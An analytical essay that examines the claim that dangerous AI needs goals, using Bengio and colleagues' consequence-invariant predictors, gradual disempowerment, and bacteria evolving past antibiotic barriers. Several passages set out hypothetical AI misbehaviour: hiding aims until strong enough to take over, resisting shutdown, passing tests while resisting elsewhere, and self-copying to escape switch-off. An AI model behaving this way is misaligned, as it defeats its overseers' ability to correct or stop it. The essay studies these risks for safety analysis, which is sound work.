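Consequence invariance means that training must not reward, rank or select a predictor because of what its forecasts would bring about. This also rules out saving several versions during training and keeping the one that makes the smallest errors after release, a procedure that would resemble the copying step in Krueger's experiments.

The formal definition swaps two futures that follow the same past and are equally likely beforehand. The swap applies everywhere, including in the predictor's answers. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to produce any given predictor before the swap as it is to produce the relabelled version of that predictor afterwards. A process that favoured predictors for causing one of the two futures would fail this test, because it would favour different predictors after the swap.

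Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast when that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could push the number towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the number was below +10 and 25% whenever it was above. But swapping left and right turns +10 into −10, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't push the number towards one without pushing it equally towards the other.

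Bengio and colleagues point out that the symmetry in this example does not rule out steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image. A predictor that forecasts 25% when the number is to the right of zero and 75% when it is to the left would pull the number towards zero from either side, and every forecast would be correct. An accurate predictor can therefore satisfy their definition and still steer. Consequence invariance only removes a reason for training to favour such a predictor.

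They also mention that the protection is limited by how many suitable symmetries exist and by whether the predictor's language can express them. In the bank example, swapping "run" and "no run" would hardly ever leave the rest of the world equally probable, because a world full of bank runs differs from a calm one in many other ways. We may therefore be able to infer little from the formal condition about which outcome a predictor brings about.

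Bengio and colleagues keep the effects of forecasts out of the current round of training, but allow observations of those effects into the data for a later round. A forecaster that ignored its own influence could follow this rule and still climb from 0.6 to 1, because each round would fit the latest record. Their design prevents the climb by having the predictor model the effects of publication and the scaffold choose among the self-consistent forecasts. If the predictor estimates those effects badly, consequence invariance will not correct the mistake.

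### The theorem and what it assumes

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause a chosen harm too often even behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far they are from ideal predictions. The theorem states that at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

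*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. *C* is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share is at most *C* × *R* in every band, and therefore overall. The hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small. Consequence invariance is supposed to keep *C* small, because training receives no direct signal favouring dangerous predictors. But training might still favour them by accident, if they shared some other feature that it rewards.

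For *R*, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and lets the chatbot gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical replies for each. This would take 10,000 wrong judgements. If each were independent and had a 1% chance, the chance of all of them happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. The figure is still a poor guide to *R*, because mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that generally underestimated the danger of slow persuasion might make all 10,000 mistakes because of one flaw. If one predictor in a thousand had that flaw, *R* would be at least about 10⁻³. They acknowledge that the rarity argument weakens if harmful errors coincide with changes that barely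 affect the loss, and that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous. They don't show that either is rare in a real network.

They also say that nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. Sampling from the bands that matter most would be especially hard, because untrained networks hardly ever predict well.

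The theorem measures danger by the ideal predictor's beliefs, which could be wrong if the data omit a hazard. The wider safety argument also depends on the assumption that the ideal predictor would itself be safe behind the guardrail, even though many individually acceptable forecasts might together cause harm. The argument does not cover attacks through cleverly worded queries, groups of interacting predictors, or agents that people build around a predictor. The paper specifies what the labelling of training text must achieve but does not give a finished method. It is best read as a plan for a safety case that still lacks its most important numbers.

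### Where a goal would enter

The forecaster that simply retrains on bank runs does steer outcomes, together with the depositors who read it, but it is hard to find a goal behind this. A goal of causing runs would predict the climb from 0.6 but not the fall from 0.4. A goal of matching the latest record would predict both, so the forecaster's behavioural goal is at most accuracy. Orseau and colleagues' test would probably class it as a device, because "publish last month's rate" is at least as short as any description that gives it a goal.

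The forecaster does not aim for a predictable world, even though it moves away from 0.5 and ends in near certainty either way. We can see this by changing the consequences, as Kenton and colleagues recommend. Suppose depositors become calmer, so that a forecast of *p* makes the true chance of a run 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Retraining from 0.9 then gives 0.74, 0.644 and 0.586, and settles at 0.5, where runs are least predictable. A forecaster that chose its forecasts to minimise squared error would publish 0 or 1 instead. A forecast of 1 would cause runs 80% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5.

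The retrained forecaster doesn't have a represented goal of causing runs either, because the number it stores doesn't guide it towards them. Accuracy is its goal only in the thin sense that a set temperature is a thermostat's goal. It also lacks a preference of the kind Bengio describes, since the starting forecast alone determines whether the outcome is panic or calm.

This changes when people select forecasters by results their forecasts helped cause. Suppose a market's two self-consistent forecasts are 5%, which keeps it calm, and 98%, which causes a panic. The second has the lower average squared error, 0.0196 against 0.0475, because panic is more predictable. A firm that tried twenty programs in separate towns and kept those with the smallest errors would keep the ones that caused panics. Each of those programs might have only a habit of forecasting high. The behavioural goal would belong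 to the firm's selection process, which would keep the calming programs if calm became more predictable.

A program that compared possible forecasts by the errors they would eventually lead to, and published the best, would have a represented goal of its own. It could go straight to 98% without retraining, and if depositors began to discount its forecasts, it could look for a more alarming one. LawZero's predictor is also supposed to know how readers will react, but that knowledge alone doesn't give it a goal. A system has a goal when it uses the knowledge to rank forecasts by what they would bring about. LawZero's scaffold does this when it chooses calm over panic, so the system as a whole has a goal, though its designers have written that goal down and other people can inspect it.

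## Which dangers need goals, once the claim is stated precisely

A forecaster that retrains on its own record can go back to predicting panic after a regulator has pushed it away from that prediction, without ever working out what its forecasts will cause. In people, persistence and foresight nearly always occur together, and the word "goal" covers both, along with several other features. We can more easily test whether danger needs goals by taking these features one at a time.

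### What the word bundles together

Someone who goes out to buy milk has five features that people associate with having a goal.

- **Convergence.** They end up with milk from many different starting points.
- **Coping with new obstacles.** If a burst pipe has closed the shop, they find another one, even if this has never happened to them before.
- **Choosing by predicted consequences.** They decide whether to walk or drive by working out what each would lead to.
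- **Inner representation.** Something in their head stands for having milk.
- **Retargetability.** A text message asking for bread instead would redirect them.

Most of the cases that divide Bengio from his critics have some of these features and lack others.

| Case | Converges | Copes with new obstacles | Chooses by predicted consequences | Represents the outcome | Easy to retarget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
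| Ball in a valley | Yes | No | No | No | No, someone has to reshape the valley |
| Thermostat | Yes | No, only with familiar ones such as an open window | No | Thinly, as a setting | Yes, with the dial |
| Natural selection | Often | Sometimes, over generations | No | No | Partly, since new surroundings favour new traits |
| Forecaster retrained on its own record | Often | No | No | Accuracy thinly, bank runs not at all | Only between forecasts that would come true |
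| Robot that plans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only natural selection and the robot cope with new obstacles. This ability also makes something hard to stop, since people who want to stop it will put new obstacles in its way. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a system can cope with new obstacles without predicting anything.

A system that chooses actions by their predicted consequences needs some way to rank those consequences, so it has at least a minimal represented goal. But a system can have a represented goal without predicting consequences, as a thermostat does when it stores a temperature setting.

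Retargetability is not dangerous in itself, since operators want a system that changes course when they ask. They lose control when the system stops their requests from having any effect.

### Asteroids and false alarms

An asteroid impact can be catastrophic without involving any goal, so "danger needs goals" is false on its broadest reading, that every catastrophe requires a goal. Nobody in the dispute believes this, but the slogan is easy to read that way.

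Even when limited to AI, the claim is too broad. Suppose an army relies on a neural network to detect missile launches, the network mistakes sunlight on clouds for a launch, and the generals retaliate. This would be an AI catastrophe, but the network would not have had the goal of starting a war under any definition of "goal". At most, it had the goal of classifying images correctly, and it failed. Bengio and his colleagues would not regard this as a counterexample, because their claim concerns loss of control, and their July 2026 paper sets honest mistakes aside. The claim should therefore be limited to people permanently losing control to AI.

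Even then, goals may not be necessary. Bengio and colleagues (2025) compare advanced AI agents to an invasive species. Predators and prey occupy different niches, but companies design AI systems to do what people do now, so AI systems and people would compete for the same niche. Native species that lose such a contest end up in a diminished role, if they survive at all. The comparison supports a warning about imbalances of power, but an invasive weed can displace native plants just by growing better in the same soil, without aiming to displace anything.

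### Losing control without a takeover

A more precise version of the claim is that people cannot permanently lose control to AI unless some AI system has a represented goal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the main challenge to this version. It describes how people could lose control without any system trying to take it.

They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but more because none of these systems can run without people. Firms need workers, so people have wages to spend, and firms then make what people want to buy. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas need people to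 hold them, so an idea that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them.

If AI systems can do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, these ties weaken. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that get most of their revenue from oil as a partial precedent. Such states depend less on taxing their citizens, and their citizens take less part in politics.

Competition drives the change. Suppose firms that let AI systems make their decisions grow by 20% a year, while firms that insist on human approval grow by 5%. If the faster firms start with 1% of the economy, they have half of it after about 34 years and 90% after about 51. The cautious firms have also grown twelvefold by then, so their owners may think they are doing well. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment,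 AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

People might notice and try to stop it, but some remedies move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everybody an income, its citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

Nobody has observed such an outcome, and the argument relies on AI systems outcompeting people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption of both. The scenario is therefore uncertain as a forecast, but that matters less here, because the claim that danger needs goals fails if the scenario is merely possible.

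A bigger difficulty for the critics is that the AI systems in the scenario, as written, have goals. Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from human interests while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". A clean counterexample requires a changed scenario. Suppose one network sets prices, another routes lorries and a third screens loan applications, each by trained habit and without representing any outcome. When circumstances change and a network performs badly, its owner retrains or replaces it. People would still lose influence, because their influence depended on firms needing them, and firms would need them no more than in the original scenario. If this altered scenario is possible, people can lose control without any AI system having a represented goal.

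Defenders could reply that the participants have goals. Managers want profits, officials want to keep their jobs, and governments want to stay ahead of their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues agree that individuals and institutions following their own incentives could drive the whole process. It also doesn't matter that nobody wants the result, because Bengio always allowed the harm to be a side effect.

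The reply is correct, but it changes the claim to "no loss of control unless somebody has a goal." That could hardly be false, since every society contains people with goals. An AI laboratory also couldn't act on it, because the goals belong to its customers.

Defenders can improve this reply by treating a firm and its networks as one system, as Bengio recommends for a predictor and the program that acts on its answers. The firm then has a goal, represented in its managers' heads or its business plan. But that goal would remain even if a laboratory removed all goals from its networks.

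Bengio and colleagues also argue in the 2025 paper that competition between companies and between countries selects for AI systems that are more autonomous and agentic. If so, systems that plan would eventually replace networks that run on habit, and gradual disempowerment would turn into the danger Bengio describes. That is plausible, since a firm would rather not retrain a network every time a road closes. But it is a prediction about what companies will buy, so it doesn't show that the loss of control requires planning.

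The other reply is that gradual disempowerment is a different danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional and caused by many agents, without a defining event. Kulveit and colleagues themselves contrast it with AI systems breaking free from human control. It doesn't require any system to resist shutdown or deceive an operator.

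This is a fair reading of what Bengio and colleagues had in mind, but it narrows their claim considerably. Gradual disempowerment would have the same result as a takeover, an irreversible loss of control that might end in extinction. David Krueger, whose work Bengio and colleagues used for their three pillars of agency, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two concerns are compatible. Anyone who wanted AI without goals in order to keep people in charge would need to know that it protects against takeovers but not against gradual disempowerment.

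### Does a behavioural goal add anything?

Another version of the claim is that people cannot permanently lose control to an AI system unless it has a behavioural goal. If a system had evaded every attempt to switch it off for ten years, the easiest way to predict its next move would be to assume that it was trying to stay on. It would therefore have a behavioural goal, as would any other system that reliably resisted people by varied means. For a single system of this kind, the claim is close to true by definition.

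Gradual disempowerment shows that the claim has some content when many systems are involved. People would lose control although that was nobody's behavioural goal. Supposing that each firm pursues profit predicts both the general drift towards pushing people aside and the exceptions to it. For example, if patients will pay much more for a human nurse, hospitals that want profits would keep their nurses. Supposing that the economy is trying to push people aside also predicts the drift, but it wrongly predicts that the nurses would be replaced. The behavioural goals therefore belong to the firms, much as the goals that predict the spread of defectors belong to the individual organisms.

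The claim is therefore false if it means that something must have loss of control as its behavioural goal. It is probably true if it means that something must have a behavioural goal of some kind, but an engineer learns very little from this, since a program that routes lorries well has one too.

Attributing a goal to a system might still serve as a warning. If operators can predict a system's behaviour better by assuming it is trying to stay on than by describing its mechanism, they should worry. But the best evidence for this would be that the system had already avoided being switched off, so the warning could come too late.

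### Bacteria on a giant plate

A more useful version of the claim involves only one feature of having a goal: choosing actions by their predicted consequences. In this version, resisting correction, deceiving people and gathering resources all require that feature.

The usual stories about dangerous AI support this. Bengio and colleagues describe a system that has the goal of preserving itself but is still weaker than people. It would hide its aims and behave well until it was strong enough to win, though it might act early, even with poor odds, if it learned that its developers were about to replace it. Each of these decisions depends on a forecast of what people will do, as does the decision of Russell's coffee-fetching agent to disable the human. If danger always worked this way, engineers could concentrate on whether anything in the system ranks actions by their effects.

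Bacteria show that it need not work this way. In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) built a dish measuring 120 by 60 centimetres, divided into bands with different amounts of an antibiotic. The bands at both ends had none, and from the next band inwards the dose rose tenfold with each step towards the middle. A layer of soft jelly on top let the bacteria swim between bands. The doses below are multiples of the smallest amount that stops the original strain from growing.

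| Drug | Doses from the ends to the middle | Time to adapt | Gain in resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim | 0, 3, 30, 300, 3,000 | 10 days | 10,000-fold |
| Ciprofloxacin | 0, 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 | 12 days | 100,000-fold |

Baym and colleagues put ordinary *E. coli* in the drug-free bands. The bacteria used up the food around them, spread outwards and stopped at the first dose they could not survive. Eventually a mutant appeared that could grow there. Its descendants spread across the new band until the next dose stopped them, and the process repeated. With each drug, bacteria eventually covered the band with the highest dose.

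*Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a similar result with another drug. The dose rose fivefold at each step, and within nine days bacteria reached the highest dose and had more than 400 times their original resistance.

The barriers are countermeasures like those doctors use, and the bacteria got past one after another although nothing on the plate predicted the next dose. The bacteria also gathered resources at one another's expense. Once a lineage had eaten the food in an area, others no longer moved into it, so some lineages completely blocked their neighbours' growth. Evolution can produce deception in the same way, if deception means any reliable way of misleading others. For example, a hoverfly that looks like a wasp keeps birds away without knowing it.

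So selection can defeat countermeasures without foresight. The experiment also shows how much help it needs.

In another set of plates, Baym and colleagues removed the intermediate doses, so the bacteria had to go straight from no drug to 3,000 times the normal lethal dose of trimethoprim, or 2,000 times that of ciprofloxacin. The bacteria failed to cross with either drug. Some partly resistant mutants appeared where the drug had seeped across the boundary, but their descendants got no further. Adding one band with an intermediate dose let the bacteria through, although it delayed them if the dose was too high.

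The intermediate band matters because it lets cells acquire the mutations they need one at a time. Suppose that surviving the highest dose takes two mutations, and that each occurs in one cell in a hundred million. Among a billion cells, about ten will have the first mutation, but the chance that any cell has both is only about one in ten million. If there is a band where the first mutation is enough to survive, those ten cells can multiply to a billion, and about ten of their descendants will also have the second. A planner could prepare for both requirements at once, but selection needs there to be a benefit from meeting one of them first.

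Selection also needs survivors. When bacteria on the plate failed to cross a barrier, a large population remained and could keep producing mutants until one got across. If Baym had disinfected the whole dish in response to the first failure, the experiment would have ended.

Selection does not always spread the best available variant, either. In the ciprofloxacin experiments, many mutants behind the advancing front were more resistant than the bacteria leading it, but they were trapped because their own relatives surrounded them. When Baym and colleagues moved three of these mutants ahead of the front, which selection could not do, all three grew at a dose that had stopped the front.

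More variation didn't help much either. Some lineages had a fault in a gene that corrects errors in copied DNA, so they mutated much faster, but they reached the highest resistance at about the same time as the others.

Bacteria may be able to do more elsewhere than the plate shows. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* reports a smaller version of the experiment, which used one laboratory strain and looked only at mutations in the bacteria's own chromosomes. Outside the laboratory, bacteria also pass resistance genes to one another, so a bacterium can acquire a defence that evolved somewhere else, against a drug its ancestors never encountered.

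An AI developer could create similar conditions by accident. Suppose a company tests each new version of a system for resistance to being switched off, and adjusts any version that fails until it passes. Some adjustments remove the resistance entirely, while others remove it only in the situations the tests cover. After many rounds, the company could have a system that looks obedient in every test and resists elsewhere, even though no version ever predicted a test or planned to mislead anyone. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite research on AI systems that recognise evaluations and behave differently during them. Foresight could explain this behaviour, but so could a habit that survived because versions with it passed the tests.

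The limits that Baym's bacteria faced would apply here too. Selection can shape a system to get past tests that the company repeats many times, but it can't reliably shape one to get past a measure that people use only once, such as cutting the power to every copy after the first takeover attempt.

A system can therefore resist correction without choosing actions by their predicted consequences. The narrower claim that holds up better is that a system needs foresight to defeat, reliably and on the first attempt, countermeasures unlike any it has met before. A trained habit might happen to work against one new obstacle, but it would be surprising if it worked against a long series of them.

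### Foresight or selection

These results suggest amending the claim to say that an AI system can reliably get round people's attempts to correct it only if it chooses actions by their predicted consequences, or if some process has repeatedly favoured versions of it because of what they caused in the world.

Bengio and colleagues come close to this in the July 2026 paper. They compare an outcome very unlikely to occur by chance to a needle in a haystack, and say that finding it reliably takes optimisation guided by a signal of how near it is. Foresight and selection are two ways of getting such a signal. A planner gets it from a model of the world, by working out which actions would bring the outcome closer, while a selection process gets it from the world, when a partly successful variant does better than its rivals. The plates without intermediate doses fit this account well, since partial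 resistance no longer let the bacteria spread any further.

The amended claim also covers the version of gradual disempowerment in which every network runs on habit. The networks have no foresight, but market pressure leads firms to keep the ones that make money and replace the rest.

The amended claim concerns systems that are hard to stop, so it does not cover every harm that restores itself. The forecaster in the bank-run example recovers from small disturbances without ranking any consequences or competing with other forecasters, but anybody can stop it by not publishing the forecasts.

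Imitation is a harder case for the claim. A language model trained only to predict text written by people has learned from many stories in which characters lie to guards, hide money and escape arrest. Suppose a program carries out whatever the model writes, and the model is partway through a story in which the operators are about to switch off an AI system. The model might continue as such stories often do, with the system copying itself to another computer. Nobody has selected the model for its effects on the world, and it may be repeating a familiar plot without working out what copying itself would achieve. In that case, it would resist correction without meeting either condition.

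If a defender widens the claim to include the foresight of the people who wrote the text, nobody can use it to show that a particular system is safe. Once foresight anywhere in a system's history counts, every system meets the condition, including a pocket calculator, because people with foresight designed it.

A better defense of the claim is that tricks borrowed from stories work only against obstacles like those in the stories. To deal with an unfamiliar obstacle, the model would have to imitate a person thinking it through, writing down how the operators would respond to each move and then picking a move. The model and the program together would then be choosing actions by their predicted consequences, even if the predictions were written as a story.

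This answers the objection for obstacles that are really new. But people have written about so many ways of evading control that a good imitator could get past many obstacles with borrowed methods alone, as a bacterium can with borrowed genes. It seems safer to accept imitation of people or other agents as a third possible source of danger. This makes the claim less elegant, but an engineer can still investigate all three sources.

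### What "no goals" would have to mean

A company that advertised an AI system as having no goals would need to show more than that researchers found no represented goal in the system's network. Searching for one would miss habits that selection had built up, and it would not cover the program that acts on the network's answers.

The company would first have to describe the whole system and say whether anything in it ranks actions by their predicted effects, as LawZero's scaffold does.

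The company would also have to account for the system's history, including how the effects of earlier versions shaped later ones. Consequence invariance is a strict standard for a single round of training, but user ratings and sales figures can also decide which version a company keeps, and this selection adds up over the years. If a company compares two versions once and keeps the better one, it adds one bit of selection, in Yudkowsky's measure. If it releases twenty variants every month and develops the next twenty from the most successful, it adds about four bits each round and roughly fifty in a year. Fifty bits is enough to find something that a random pick would hit about once in a quadrillion tries, provided that partial successes are also favored along the way.

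Selection can occur even if nobody at the company chooses anything. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text went into the data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small. But the pattern spread because people found it worth sharing, so a company could pick up a trait that had spread through its effects on readers, even if it never measured the effects of its own product.

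The choice of training data needs the same scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could select the data so that even an honest predictor's answers pushed people towards harm. The foresight would then belong to whoever chose the data, and we couldn't find it by examining the predictor alone.

Competition between companies is harder to deal with. Suppose several firms sell AI advisers, and each trains its adviser without using customers' reactions. Customers will still renew some subscriptions and cancel others. If one adviser happens to make people more dependent on it, its firm will grow, the others may close, and new firms will imitate the survivor. The advisers on sale would then be the ones that influence people most, even though no firm had ever rewarded its system for influencing people.
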